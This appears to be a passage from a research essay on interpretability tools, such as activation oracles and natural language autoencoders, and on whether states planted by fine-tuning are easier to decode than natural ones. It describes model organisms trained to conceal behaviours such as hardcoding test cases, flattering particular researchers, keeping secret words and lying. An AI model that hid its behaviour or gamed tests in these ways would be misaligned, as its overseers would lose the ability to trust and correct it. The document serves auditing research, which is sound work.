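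Those two figures probably come from models that the team later replaced. On average, 11.2% of the KTO training pairs had a user's message where the assistant's reply should have been, so the models learned to invent user messages. In a targeted test, the worst-affected model did this in 66.3% of its responses, which fell to 0.6% after the team corrected the data and retrained it. A decoder reading the faulty models might have picked up a confusion between user and assistant that was unrelated to the planted behaviour. Researchers who plant states should check for such side effects before attributing a decoder's results to the route.

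The researchers instilled each behaviour with a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights, and froze it before training a second adapter to conceal the behaviour. The supervised and KTO versions of a model therefore contain the same instilled weights and differ only in the second adapter, which makes them useful for testing decoders. However, the data for both kinds of concealment also included 1,000 demonstrations of the behaviour, so even the "document" models had trained on some transcripts.

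### Broad post-training

Chat models acquire most of their natural habits differently. Developers usually train a model first on varied example conversations, then on its own replies, using judgements from people, other models or automatic checks. Developers deliberately train models to refuse some requests, but sycophancy is usually a by-product, because people tend to give higher ratings to replies that agree with them.

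This training has many aims and teaches mainly by example and reward, so demonstrations resemble it more closely than documents do. But internet text describes chatbots that flatter and refuse, so a model may also have learned about these habits from documents. Post-training may not create the habits from nothing, either. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, cite earlier research suggesting that fine-tuning mostly adjusts existing abilities, and that some directions governing behaviour are the same before and after chat training.

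### How success varied with the route

Sheshadri and colleagues tested auditing tools by giving them to an investigating agent, Claude Haiku 4.5. The agent could always chat with the target model and usually had one further tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and a language model judged whether any was right. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each tool.

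Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models trained with documents and supervised concealment, but in 22.2% on models trained with transcripts and KTO. Most of these tools don't use activations, so this difference is weak evidence about decoders. The best tool has the target continue many pieces of raw text without a chat format, and this text resembles the target's training documents. With this tool, the agent succeeded in 86.6% of runs on document-trained models with supervised concealment and 82.6% on document-trained models with KTO, compared with 58.0% across all models. Much of the advantage of documents therefore comes from what the models write when prompted.

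The five white-box tools are more relevant because they use the model's internals. They are AOs, sparse autoencoders (which split activations into many separate features), the logit lens (which converts an activation directly into likely next words) and two kinds of steering. The table compares the agent's average success with these tools to its success with chat alone.

| How the behaviour was instilled | Supervised concealment | KTO concealment |
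|---|---|---|
| Documents | Rose from 40.2% to 46.9% | Fell by 3.5 points |
| Transcripts | Stayed at about 34% | Fell by 3.8 points |

Honesty steering probably distorts the averages that make activation-reading tools look harmful on KTO models. Steering the target towards honesty cut success across all models from 35.5% to 22.3%, a loss of 13.2 points. The loss was 11 points on document-trained models with supervised concealment, so it must have averaged about 14 points on the other three groups. If it was 14 points on each of them, the other four tools lowered the agent's success by only about one point on KTO models and raised it by about 11 points on the easiest group. A test of decoders should leave out honesty steering, because it changes the model's output and doesn't decode anything.

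Only a few clear figures are available for AOs alone. On document-trained models with supervised concealment, the agent did better with AOs than with chat alone on eight of the 14 behaviours. The most striking case was scepticism about AI regulation, which the agent identified in 14 of 16 runs with AOs and in one of 16 without them. It identified this behaviour in eight runs with sparse autoencoders and in 15 with the two black-box tools that worked best for it.

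This is good evidence that AOs can help, but the conditions were favourable. The researchers developed their tools on 12 models with six of the behaviours, including this one, and all 12 had learned concealment through supervised training. The tools may therefore work better on those models than on the KTO models for reasons unrelated to what the activations contain.

The AO tool was also quite limited. The AO read layer 40 activations from 50 general prompts and was queried with the same broad question five times at every token. The agent could not choose the prompts or the question. No white-box tool helped the agent find one of the behaviours, which was giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. If none of the 50 prompts came from an Anthropic researcher, the state may have been absent from the activations the AO read.

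### What an agent's success implies about a decoder

An agent can succeed without the decoder's help and can fail even when the decoder's output contains the answer. Suppose it finds the behaviour through chat alone with probability c. Let e be the probability that the decoder's output contains enough evidence, and u the probability that the agent turns this evidence into a correct guess. If the decoder doesn't otherwise affect the investigation, and the two ways of succeeding are independent, the overall success rate is

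s = c + (1 − c) · e · u

For the regulation example, c is 1/16 and s is 14/16, so e · u is about 0.87. Since u can't exceed 1, e must be at least that large. A large improvement is therefore good evidence that the decoder's output contained something useful, although 16 runs leave some uncertainty.

A small improvement is much less informative. The five white-box tools raised success on the easiest group from 40.2% to 46.9%, which gives an e · u of about 0.11. If the agent used evidence perfectly, the tools supplied enough of it in 11% of the cases that chat would have missed. If the agent used only a fifth of the evidence, they supplied enough in 56%. Both are consistent with the agent's success rate.

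The formula also can't produce a success rate below c, so the losses on KTO models must mean that some tools interfered with the investigation. Sheshadri and colleagues found several ways this happens. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to misalignment they didn't have, and the agent pursued these false leads. In other cases, the agent had the evidence but failed to use it. For a model that hardcodes test cases in programming tasks, the sparse autoencoder found features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent then asked only general questions about puzzles and code.

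The researchers also ran evaluations without an agent, which come closer to measuring a decoder. In one, a language model read all of a tool's outputs and made ten guesses. In another, a judge that knew the true behaviour decided whether each output was strong evidence for it, and the tool succeeded on a target model if at least 10% of the outputs met that standard. The second evaluation doesn't depend on thinking of the right hypothesis, but a judge that knows the answer may see hints of it where there are none, so it should also score outputs from models without the behaviour. With that control, comparing the four training combinations would measure the decoder much more directly than the agent's success does.

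### Traces on unrelated text

Narrow training can change a model's activations even on text that has nothing to do with the training topic. Minder and colleagues demonstrated this with a method they call the activation difference lens. They ran a fine-tuned model and its original on the same 10,000 samples of ordinary text and subtracted one activation from the other at a middle layer:

δ = h(fine-tuned) − h(original)

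They averaged δ over all samples, separately for each of the first five token positions. Averaging removes what varies between texts and keeps what fine-tuning changed everywhere. They then used Patchscopes and the logit lens to turn each average into a list of words. They also steered the fine-tuned model by adding the average, scaled up as far as possible while keeping its writing coherent, and read what it wrote.

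The researchers applied this to 33 model organisms, based on seven original models with one to 32 billion parameters. They trained the models with false facts themselves and took the others from earlier studies:

- 20 had trained on synthetic documents containing false facts, such as bad advice on baking cakes;
- six had trained on harmful advice about medicine, finance or extreme sports, which also made them misbehave more widely;
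- six hinted at a secret word without saying it;
- one had acquired a love of cats from training on sequences of numbers.

At the best of the five positions, 20% to 80% of the top 20 words from Patchscopes were relevant to the training topic, depending on the model and the type of organism. Steering produced text that closely resembled the training data. For example, the steered cake model could produce recipes when asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist.

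They then gave these results to an agent based on GPT-5 and asked it to describe the fine-tuning. The agent generally had to identify the broad topic to get a grade of 2 out of 5, and higher grades required details. The table gives the share of organisms for which the agent's average grade reached each level.

| What the agent had | Grade of at least 2 | Grade of at least 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Lens results and five questions to the models | 91% | 30% |
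| Lens results and no questions | 82% | 24% |
| Fifty questions and no lens results | 39% | 1% |

The agent without the lens could also question both models, so access to the original doesn't explain the difference. But even with the lens, the agent usually learned only the general topic. Finding out that a model trained on text about cakes is much easier than finding out that it believes cakes should bake at 450 degrees. A test that gives full credit for the topic will therefore make states produced by narrow training look easier to read than they are.

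### Evidence of overfitting

Minder and colleagues suspect these traces are a form of overfitting. If every training example is about baking, the model can improve its predictions by always shifting them towards baking, whatever the input.

They tested this by undoing the change along the direction of δ while leaving everything else in the activation alone. If P is the projection onto that direction, the edited activation is

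h̃ = P · h(original) + (I − P) · h(fine-tuned)

where I leaves a vector unchanged. If the trace is overfitting, this edit should make the model worse at predicting its fine-tuning data and better at predicting other text.

Both happened in a Qwen and a Llama model, on average across three sets of false facts. In a small Gemma model, the edit also harmed predictions of the fine-tuning data, but it made predictions of other text slightly worse. The researchers think fine-tuning had changed the Gemma model's activations so much that any such edit would be disruptive. In support of this, control edits along differences between randomly chosen activations did more damage in Gemma than in the other two models. The evidence for overfitting is therefore good for the Qwen and Llama models but incomplete for Gemma.

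The fine-tuning method doesn't seem to be responsible for the traces. Most of the organisms used LoRA adapters, but when the researchers retrained three models by updating all their weights, the traces became slightly stronger.

### Mixing in unrelated data

If narrow data causes the traces, adding varied data should weaken them. Minder and colleagues kept the 40,000 documents and mixed in up to 80,000 samples of web text. Even 4,000 samples reduced the traces considerably. With 40,000 samples, as many as there were documents, no agent averaged a grade above 2 in any setting. With 80,000, steering results were close to those of models without fine-tuning, although the Qwen model's lists still contained some relevant words.

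Mixing also weakened the false beliefs. The researchers measured belief by averaging scores on a multiple-choice question, an open question and a choice between a true and a false account of the world. Llama 3.2 1B lost its traces with 4,000 samples of web text, but its belief score also fell. The losses in Qwen and Gemma were considerably smaller. Training Qwen on fewer documents also weakened both its traces and its belief. Some of the apparent effect of breadth is therefore due to weaker belief.

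The models trained on harmful advice make it easier to distinguish a state that is hard to find from one that is weak. Adding ordinary chat data to their training reduced the traces but left most of the misbehaviour in place, so broader training data can make a state harder to find without making it much weaker. Some traces survived, and the agent with the lens still did better than one with 50 questions and no lens.

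These results offer another explanation for part of the pattern in AuditBench. The transcript data contained equal parts demonstrations and ordinary conversations, the ratio at which the traces in Minder and colleagues' experiments had mostly disappeared. The ordinary conversations, rather than the use of demonstrations, may be why the white-box tools helped less on transcript-trained models. The smaller number of training steps could have had the same effect. These are inferences, since the two studies used different models and Sheshadri and colleagues did not vary the mixture.

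### The comparison with chat training

Minder and colleagues also applied their method to ordinary chat training by comparing three chat models with their versions from before that training. They found no clear traces. The main exception was seven Chinese phrases, such as "under the condition", at one position in a Qwen model, which may or may not be related to chat. They didn't have the real training data, so they used a public collection of chat data to judge relevance.

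Three models trained on images and questions about biomedicine, food or satellite pictures fell in between. The traces were faint, but the agent that relied on the lens alone clearly did better than one with 50 questions and no lens. These models' training data was also more varied than the narrow organisms'. Minder and colleagues measured variety by the average similarity between examples in a dataset, and builders of planted tests could report the same number to show how narrow their training was.

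The researchers also compared a model from before chat training with one that had been through both chat training and training on false facts. The agent identified the false facts about as well as before. The researchers conclude that narrow training leaves artificially strong signals compared with realistic post-training.

That conclusion is reasonable for traces on unrelated text, but it doesn't show that natural states are hard to read. Averaging over 10,000 unrelated texts hides any state that is active only in particular contexts. If a refusal state is active in one text in a thousand, it contributes a thousandth of its size to the average. A decoder given an activation from the end of a harmful prompt doesn't have this problem. Broad training can also produce states that are easy to read when they are active. Refusal, for example, comes from broad training, and a single direction in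 Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct carries most of its tested effect.

The lens also has an advantage over most decoders because it compares the fine-tuned model with the original. Patchscopes produced far fewer relevant words from the fine-tuned models' average activations than from the differences. An AO usually receives single activations, where the trace is mixed with everything else the model represents. The trace can still be useful to an AO, since Karvonen and colleagues used AOs to uncover secrets and misalignment that came from fine-tuning. But the results for activation differences can't be used to estimate how much narrow training raises an AO's score.

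### Does narrow training make planted states easier to read?

Given the evidence so far, narrow training very likely makes the topic of a planted state easier to find on unrelated text. The overfitting tests provide a mechanism, and the traces weaken as the data becomes more varied. This plausibly also raises decoders' scores on planted states above their scores on natural ones, though none of these experiments measured that.

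The main difficulty is that researchers who change the route usually change several other things too. AuditBench used more documents than transcripts, and unlike the transcripts, the documents had no reported unrelated data and described the behaviour in words. Mixing changes both the strength of a belief and the breadth of the training. KTO changes what a model will admit and may also affect how strongly it shows the behaviour. Ordinary post-training differs from all the planted routes in breadth, amount and type of feedback, and it doesn't usually include training to hide a particular habit.

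*The Model Organism Lottery* provides the best evidence that how a model acquired a quirk affects decoder scores, beyond the effect of behavioural strength. Its models showed each quirk about equally often, yet the most realistic route still gave some of the lowest AO scores, which fits the idea that narrow training inflates decoder scores. However, models that show a quirk equally often may still differ in how strongly they represent it internally.

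### A comparison that would separate the causes

A cleaner experiment would instil one behaviour in copies of the same original model, using documents or transcripts, with or without an equal amount of unrelated data. Each copy would then receive no concealment training, supervised concealment training or KTO, giving 12 versions in total. Researchers would choose checkpoints that show the behaviour equally often and measure the activation shift in each to see whether the internal strengths also match. If they don't, researchers could train more versions at other strengths and compare only those that match on both measures. They would also need to record the number of training steps, because mixing in unrelated data adds steps unless they remove some of the original examples.

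The same decoder, trained from the original model, would then read activations from all 12 versions, both on unrelated text and on prompts that trigger the behaviour. If narrow training helps the decoder only on unrelated text, the traces are a problem for tests that use general prompts, as AuditBench does, but not necessarily for tests that read the state while it is active. Researchers would need to repeat the experiment with several behaviours and training runs, given how much the order of routes varied in *The Model Organism Lottery*.

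This would separate the effects of different ways of planting a state, but comparing planted states with natural ones would take another step. Refusal is a good candidate because developers teach it with examples that researchers can isolate in an open post-training dataset. One model would train on the whole dataset, with the refusals mixed in. A second would train on the dataset without the refusals, then on the refusals alone. Both would see the same examples, but only the first would learn to refuse in the ordinary way.

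The researchers would match the two models on how often they refuse and how far their activations move along the refusal direction, then run the decoder on the same harmful prompts. If the decoder read the second model better, narrow training would be the most likely reason. If it read both equally well, the gap between planted and natural scores would need another explanation, at least for refusal. The result might not hold for sycophancy, which mostly arises without anyone writing examples of it, so the researchers would have no set of examples to remove and teach separately.

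## Varying whether the state comes from context or weights

A researcher who wants a chat model to treat its user as a nurse could write "The user is a nurse" in the system prompt, or fine-tune the model on conversations whose answers suit a nurse and leave the system prompt neutral. If the user asks for packed lunch ideas, both models might suggest food that stays fresh through a long shift.

The decoder has to find the same fact in both replies. With the system prompt, the word "nurse" is a few dozen tokens back and attention can carry it forward, so the decoder can succeed by text inversion. After fine-tuning, the answer is not in the context, so the decoder has to infer it from how the new weights changed the activation or guess it from the mention of lunch.

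Let f(W, x) be the activation that a model with weights W computes at the end of a text x. With W₀ for the original weights, p for the system prompt and ΔW for the change made by fine-tuning, the two activations are

h(context) = f(W₀, p + x)

h(weights) = f(W₀ + ΔW, x)

Researchers usually train the decoder on activations computed with W₀. Moving the fact from context to weights therefore removes the text that holds the answer and also gives the decoder activations from a model it was not trained on. Either change could lower the score. A natural disposition such as refusal has a different form, f(W₀, x), because it comes from W₀ itself. Neither way of planting a state reproduces this combination of original weights and a text that doesn't contain the answer.

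### The Activation Oracle evaluations

Karvonen and colleagues tested their AOs on four auditing tasks, three of them from earlier work by Cywiński and colleagues on models that keep secrets:

- **Secret word.** Twenty copies of Gemma-2-9B-IT play the game Taboo. Each has learned to help the user guess a word such as "moon" without ever saying it, and the word never appears in the training data.
- **User gender.** Copies of the same model have learned to answer as if the user were of one gender, and to deny knowing it.
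- **Hidden instruction.** A copy of Llama-3.3-70B follows instructions written in base64, a standard encoding that turns text into strings of letters and digits, and does not reveal them.
- **Harmful advice.** Six copies of Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B-IT have trained on bad advice about medicine, finance or extreme sports.

For the three secrets, the researchers used prompts that try to extract the secret, such as "What gender do you have on file for me?" They gave the AO the activations from each prompt and asked it one direct question. They wrote two questions for each task and kept the one that did better on validation prompts. For harmful advice, they gave the AO the differences between the fine-tuned and original models' activations on the first ten tokens of a request for a joke. An agent based on GPT-5 then used ten of the AO's answers to work out what the model had trained on.

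| State | Where the content was | AO | Best earlier white-box method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret word | Weights | 21% | 4% |
| User gender | Weights | Better than the earlier method | Sparse autoencoders |
| Hidden instruction | Context, in encoded form | 59% | 52% |
| Harmful advice | Weights | About 2 out of 5 | About 2 out of 5 |

The two tasks use models of very different sizes, and one requires an exact word while the other requires a short phrase, which GPT-4.1 extracted from the AO's longer answer. Comparing 59% with 21% therefore doesn't establish that context is easier to read than weights. The earlier methods also did far better on the hidden instruction, so the difference is not specific to AOs.

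The hidden instruction isn't a clean example of a context state either. Karvonen and colleagues write that none of the three secrets can be recovered from the prompt alone. That is true of the secret word and the gender, but the instruction is encoded in base64, a public encoding that a capable language model can often decode. An AO could therefore recover the encoded string from the activations and decode it without help from the target. According to Anthropic's summary, this was the only task where AOs didn't match or beat every other method, because ordinary prompting could get the model to reveal the instruction.

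The grade for harmful advice means less than it seems to, because a grade of 2 requires only the rough topic, as in the tests of the activation difference lens. Higher grades were hardly attainable, since half of the training data was ordinary chat and only one of the six models gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions at a significant rate (18%). The AO did nearly as well as it could, but it mostly found the topic.

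### Training on context and testing on weights

In all of the AO's training tasks, the answer depended on text that the original model had just processed: a system prompt, a passage to classify or the neighbouring words. Most of the evaluations used facts that fine-tuning had put into the weights. The AO's success on these is good evidence that a decoder trained on context can read some states that come from weights, because the AO could not have learned from the text or its own weights that a particular copy's word was "moon".

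How well this transfer works depends heavily on the setup. An AO trained only on questions about system prompts named the secret word 4.4% of the time when given activations from the whole prompt, but 21.6% of the time when given only the activation from the token that opens the assistant's turn. Testing only with whole-prompt activations would have made it look as though almost nothing transfers from context to weights.

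Training settings also mattered. On user gender, where guessing gives 50%, an AO trained only on system prompts reached 91% at its best learning rate and 65% at the next best. An AO trained on the full mixture was much less sensitive to the learning rate. In Qwen3-8B, training on system prompts alone gave poor results on secret words, and adding the other tasks helped a lot.

Karvonen and colleagues did not plant the same fact in both context and weights, so these results don't show whether a decoder's score on one predicts its score on the other. Whether either score predicts performance on natural states is a separate question, because the AO shares the model's natural habits and may answer correctly without using the activations.

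### Applying an unchanged verbalizer to fine-tuned copies

Researchers also train each NLA on a single model, but auditors would often want to use it on fine-tuned copies of that model. In *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) tested this using the published NLAs for four models and twelve copies of those models that each conceal the word "moon", "ship" or "snow". The NLAs described every token in 384 transcripts, and the descriptions named the concealed word at 14% of positions in Llama-3.3-70B, 20% in Qwen2.5-7B, 26% in Gemma-3-12B and 27% in Gemma-3-27B.

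Text inversion cannot explain this, because the prompts contain none of the three words and the text up to the reply is identical for the three copies of each model. Over that shared text, the NLAs' descriptions mentioned the copy's own word at 12% to 25% of positions and another copy's word at no more than 2.8%. At one token of one prompt, for example, the description mentioned the moon for one copy of Gemma-3-12B, a ship for another and snow for the third.

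These percentages are shares of positions, while the AO's 21% is the share of its answers that were right, so they are not comparable. The percentages also don't measure an auditor's chance of success. An auditor who reads every description is very likely to see the word somewhere, but has to recognise it as the secret among many other words.

In the same study, Torrielli and colleagues also tested states that come from context. They applied two of the NLAs to Liars' Bench, a collection of transcripts in which models lie or answer honestly. For Llama, 85.5% of the descriptions that mentioned deception came from transcripts where a system prompt ordered the model to lie, and 67.5% came from system messages. For Gemma-3-27B, the figures were 55.8% and 42.8%.

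When a prompt plants deception, many of the apparent detections may only reflect the prompt. The shares would be less striking if such transcripts also made up most of the data. The replies provide better evidence, since the Llama NLA mentioned deception at 4.5% of positions in lying replies and 0.6% in honest ones. But where a prompt ordered the lie, attention may have carried that order into the reply's activations.

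### Recovering the secret word from activation differences

*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, from October 2026, removes most of the text's contribution. Blasi Núñez and colleagues subtracted the original model's activation from each fine-tuned model's activation on the same input, as the activation difference lens does, and had the NLA describe the difference.

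NLAs train only on single activations, so it was unclear whether they could describe a difference between activations. The researchers first tested this with word analogies inside the original models. They added and subtracted activations for three words, as in king − man + woman. At the best-suited position, the expected fourth word appeared in 80% to 87% of the NLA's descriptions, and the subtracted word almost never appeared.

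They then took differences for 20 secret-word copies of each of the four models, using 20 neutral prompts. They sampled four descriptions of each difference and counted a success if any contained the secret word. This worked for most copies. It worked best at positions before the user's prompt, either in the chat template or in the standard system prompt "You are a helpful assistant." In Gemma-3-12B, the weakest of the four, most of the signal was at the word "a" in that sentence.

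An activation depends only on its own token and the ones before it, so at these early positions it is the same whatever the user asks. An auditor can therefore recover the word without designing a prompt and before the model writes anything. But all 20 prompts give the same difference vector at each early position, so success there tends to be all or nothing for a given copy. Within the user's prompt, success was lower, mostly below 30%, but more even across copies.

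The early positions also make the secret word a doubtful stand-in for natural states. Some information about the word is present before the user has asked for anything, probably as one of the traces on unrelated text that *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* describes. A decision to refuse cannot be present that early, because the model has not yet processed a request. A decoder could score highly on secret words at those positions and still read refusals poorly.

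### Weaker results on emergent misalignment

The NLAs did less well on states broader than a single word. Blasi Núñez and colleagues tested them on three copies of Qwen2.5-7B trained on harmful advice, and compared them with a newly trained AO and the activation difference lens. An agent used each tool's output to identify the training, without questioning the models. A control agent had no tool output but could ask both models up to five questions. Grades range from 1 to 5 and are averaged over five runs.

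| Training topic | Activation difference lens | AO | NLA | Questions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky finance | 4.20 | 4.73 | 2.93 | 1.93 |
| Bad medical advice | 2.93 | 2.00 | 2.80 | 1.87 |
| Extreme sports | 3.53 | 2.80 | 2.27 | 1.60 |
| Average | 3.55 | 3.18 | 2.67 | 1.80 |

The NLA's descriptions usually opened with a genre, such as a blog article, and mentioned the topic only in passing. The agent mistook the genre for the main finding, so part of the NLA's deficit may come from how the agent used the descriptions. Scoring the descriptions alone would separate this effect from flaws in the descriptions themselves. The tools' ranking also varies by topic, although the same kind of fine-tuning produced all three states.

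### Training a decoder on planted differences

In a further experiment, Blasi Núñez and colleagues continued training the two smallest NLAs on activation differences from six secret-word copies, mixed with word analogies. The reward for a description was

r = r(reconstruction) + α · m

where m is 1 if the description contains the right word and 0 otherwise, and α sets the size of the bonus. They then tested the NLAs on seven copies with other secret words. With α = 1, the share of descriptions that named the right word rose from 9.2% to 35.8% for Qwen2.5-7B, but only from 5.9% to 10.0% for Gemma-3-12B. Mentions of wrong words mostly stayed below 2%, so the Qwen NLA had not simply learned to list more nouns. It did pick up a tendency to say "snow" for several unrelated copies, in up to 12.6% of descriptions.

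With α = 0.5, the Qwen NLA began producing words about hints and secrets at almost every position, whatever the input. It had learned to output what the planted states have in common. Anyone who trains a decoder on planted states should therefore test it on natural ones before and after training, since higher scores on planted states may come partly from learning what planted-state tests usually contain.

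### Reading the weights directly

Some tools read the change in weights instead of activations. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (2025) describes an adapter that lets a fine-tuned model answer questions about how it differs from the original. *LoRAcles* describes language models that take the weights of a LoRA adapter as input and answer questions about them. The researchers trained up to 100,000 adapters, each on a small set of documents, and then trained the language models on questions about those documents. According to the *LoRAcle* model card, the language model receives the weight change as a set of compressed vectors, so nobody has to run the fine-tuned model.

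The *LoRAcles* paper reports the best results so far on AuditBench. The card for one version, *dynamic loracle qwen3 14b*, lists a peak of 48.2%, counting a success when at least one of six answers matched the behaviour. According to the card, judging against loose paraphrases inflates scores by a factor of roughly 1.3 to 2.5.

LoRAcles can't read a state that exists only in context, because a system prompt leaves the weights unchanged. They describe what a model has learned, not what is active in a particular reply. To read refusal or sycophancy, a LoRAcle would need the weight change from chat training, which is far broader than a typical adapter. *LoRAcles* reports some success with fine-tunes that updated every weight, but it also says that the tools hallucinate and currently find only the most salient changes. At best, LoRAcles could offer independent evidence that a disposition is in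 the weights.

### Separate labels for storage and trigger

Refusal and sycophancy depend on both weights and context. The weights dispose the model to refuse certain requests and to side with the user, but it does neither until the context contains such a request or a stated opinion. Labeling these states "weights" would group them with a secret word that is readable before the user's prompt, while labeling them "context" would group them with a fact that the system prompt spells out.

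*Behavioral Couplings* (2026) separates the roles of context and weights in planted states. The researchers fine-tuned models to link one behaviour to another, then used a system prompt that mentioned only one of the pair. In one example, the prompt gave the model a strong preference for owls and the questions were about its favourite tree. In the fine-tuned models, the linked behaviour appeared with every wording of the prompt, though at different rates. It never appeared in models without the fine-tuning, so the prompt was triggering a link stored in the weights.

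A test report should therefore label separately where the model stores the disposition and what triggers it. The table gives both labels for two planted states and for the anchors. Some entries, such as the source of evaluation awareness, are plausible guesses.

| State | Storage | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Secret word (planted) | Weights, from narrow fine-tuning | Little or none: readable before the user's prompt |
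| Hidden instruction (planted) | Instruction in context, habit of obeying it in weights | The encoded text |
| Refusal | Weights, from chat training | A harmful request |
| Sycophancy on Scruples | Weights, probably from chat training | The user's stated preference |
| Censored topics | Weights, for both the facts and the denial | A question on the topic |
| Language switching | Weights, probably from faulty translations | Unclear |
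| Ignored tool result | Arithmetic in weights, problem in context | A result that conflicts with the model's own |
| Hidden reward formula | Formula in context, habit of following it in weights | The request for a number |
| Evaluation awareness | Weights, probably from text about tests | Signs of a test in the transcript |
| Unwritten mathematics | Skill in weights, problem in context | The demand for an immediate answer |

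Every natural state in the table depends on the weights, and nearly all have a trigger that a reader can see in the transcript. The closest planted counterpart is therefore a fine-tuned habit that appears only under a particular condition, tested on prompts that meet that condition. A test that uses general prompts may miss the habit, as may have happened in AuditBench with the model that flatters only Anthropic researchers.

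### A paired experiment

To isolate this axis, researchers would plant one proposition in both ways and keep everything else as similar as possible. A comparison of just two versions would mix the effect of missing text with the effect of unfamiliar weights, so the experiment needs a third version:

1. The original model, with "The user is a nurse" in the system prompt.
2. A model fine-tuned on that proposition, with a neutral system prompt of the same length.
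3. A model fine-tuned to the same extent on an unrelated proposition, with "The user is a nurse" in the system prompt.

If the decoder does worse on version 3 than on version 1, the unfamiliar weights are making the state harder to read. If it does worse on version 2 than on version 3, the missing text is making it harder. Running the decoder on the original model with the neutral prompt would show how often it outputs "nurse" when that state hasn't been planted.

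To match the wording, the researchers could write a pool of sentences that state the proposition, fine-tune on the whole pool, and put a sample from it in the system prompt. All versions would process the same user message and prewritten reply, and the decoder would receive activations only from those shared tokens.

The strength of the state is harder to equalise. *Cognitive Expert Language Models Better Align with the Corresponding Brain Systems* (2026) compares six specialised versions of a model made by prompting with six made by fine-tuning. Fine-tuning moved the versions' internal representations 1.4 to 6.8 times further apart than prompting did, and the difference grew in later layers. Unless the states were matched for strength, a comparison of context and weights would partly reflect this difference.

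*The System Prompt Illusion* (2026), which covers 17 models, adds that system prompts change some layers more than others. The researchers should therefore match the activation shift at the layer the decoder reads, measuring each shift relative to the same model without the planted proposition.

Researchers can match a LoRA adapter's shift to the prompt's by multiplying the adapter's weight change by a number c between 0 and 1. Suppose the prompt produces a shift of 0.2 and the full adapter produces a shift of 0.8. The shift is a squared distance, so if the change in the activation is proportional to c, the shift is proportional to c². Setting c to 0.5 then reduces the adapter's shift to 0.2. The weakened model may act on the proposition less often than the prompted model. If so, researchers should run the comparison twice, once matching internal strength and once matching behaviour.

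In versions 1 and 3, a text-only reader can find the answer in the system prompt, so the decoder's lead over that reader isn't useful for comparing the versions. The researchers should compare the decoder's raw scores and report the text-only scores beside them.

The same design can test a disposition, which brings it closer to the anchors. The researchers would plant the rule "agree with any opinion the user gives" by prompt in one version and by fine-tuning in another. In each, they would ask the decoder whether the model is deferring to the user, once when the user has given an opinion and once when the user has not. The effect of the trigger is

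T = score with the trigger − score without it

where the score is again the difference in log-probability between "yes" and "no", averaged over cases. Researchers can also measure T for natural sycophancy in the original model, where they have no version without the disposition to compare against. T will be positive even for a decoder that notices only the opinion, so they also need cases where the user gives an opinion but the model does not defer to it.

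No published study appears to have run either version of this experiment with a decoder. The closest is the comparison of specialised models, but it measured how well their representations matched brain recordings. There is good evidence that decoders can read some states from weights without help from the text, but no measurement of how much harder this is than reading the same state from context. A fine-tuned disposition with a trigger seems the best planted predictor for refusal and sycophancy, but this is an inference from their shared structure.

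## Varying how new the concept is

Any decoder built from a chat model has already learned a word for refusal, processed many examples of it and refuses harmful requests itself. Planted states are usually new in some way, because researchers try to rule out guessing. For example, they give an invented person a random favourite food, or train a model to hide a random word. A decoder may therefore score higher on refusal than on a planted state without being any better at reading refusal from activations.

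### Three measures of novelty

Concept novelty has at least three parts, and a state can be new in one and familiar in another.

**Vocabulary** refers to whether an ordinary word exists for the concept. To measure this, researchers can give a model a one-word instruction, then a full definition, and compare how much of the behaviour each produces. If the word works nearly as well as the definition, the concept has a usable name. For states that nobody can turn into an instruction, researchers could count how many words people need to describe the state well enough for others to sort labelled cases.

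**Coverage** is whether the decoder's training included the concept. The simplest way to measure it is to count the training examples that mention the concept, counting answers and surrounding text separately. An AO's training to predict nearby words includes almost any common word, but its classification questions cover only a few properties. Counting misses paraphrases and related skills. A better method is to remove the matching examples, retrain the decoder and see how far its score falls, which is practical for small models.

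**Conflict** is how strongly the right answer contradicts what the decoder already believes. Researchers can ask the decoder the question without activations and compare the probability of the right answer, a, with that of its favourite wrong answer, b:

conflict = log p(b) − log p(a)

Suppose the planted fact is that Maria Silva's favourite food is pizza. The decoder has no information about her and gives pizza a probability of 5% and pasta 10%. With natural logarithms, the conflict is 0.7. If the planted fact is instead that cakes bake at 450°F, and the decoder gives 450 a probability of 1% and 350 a probability of 90%, the conflict is 4.5. The decoder gives both planted answers a low probability, but it strongly favours another answer only in the cake example.

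### Questions that need no activations

Many published tests can't show whether a decoder can handle new concepts, because a model given only the text can pass them. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, using six sets of factual questions from earlier decoder research. Privileged information here means information available from a model's internals but not from prompting the model. In these tests, the target model processed a text about, for example, a country or an athlete, and the decoder had to name the country's currency or the athlete's sport from the activations.

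Patchscopes and a trained LatentQA decoder were compared with an ordinary copy of the target model given the text and the question. The scores are averages over the six tasks.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| LatentQA decoder | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Ordinary model with the text | 0.64 | 0.68 |

Although the averages for Llama were equal, the LatentQA decoder did significantly better than the ordinary model on both tasks about athletes and significantly worse on one about the origins of foods. Neither method had a general advantage over reading the text.

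Li and colleagues then tested whether the activations contain enough of the text for a decoder to work in the same way. They trained a model on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct a text from its activations. Given the layer 15 activations of every token, the model reconstructed the text almost word for word. An ordinary Llama that received only these reconstructions also averaged 0.64. Reconstruction from a single activation was much worse, though it kept some of the sentence structure. These tasks can't rule out that the decoder relied on text inversion, though the results don't prove that it did.

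### Facts about invented people

Li and colleagues created PersonaQA to test decoders on facts that the text does not contain. They invented 72 people, gave each a country and five favourites, such as a food and a sport, and fine-tuned the target on 500 biographies and interviews per person. The target then processed only "My name is" and the name, and the decoder had to supply the facts. There are three versions:

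- In the original, the facts fit the name. Mohammad Aziz comes from Pakistan and likes cricket.
- In the shuffled version, the facts are real but randomly assigned. Mohammad Aziz comes from France and likes skiing.
- In the fantasy version, even the words are invented. Gravos Brixuna comes from Veloria and likes Zephyrball.

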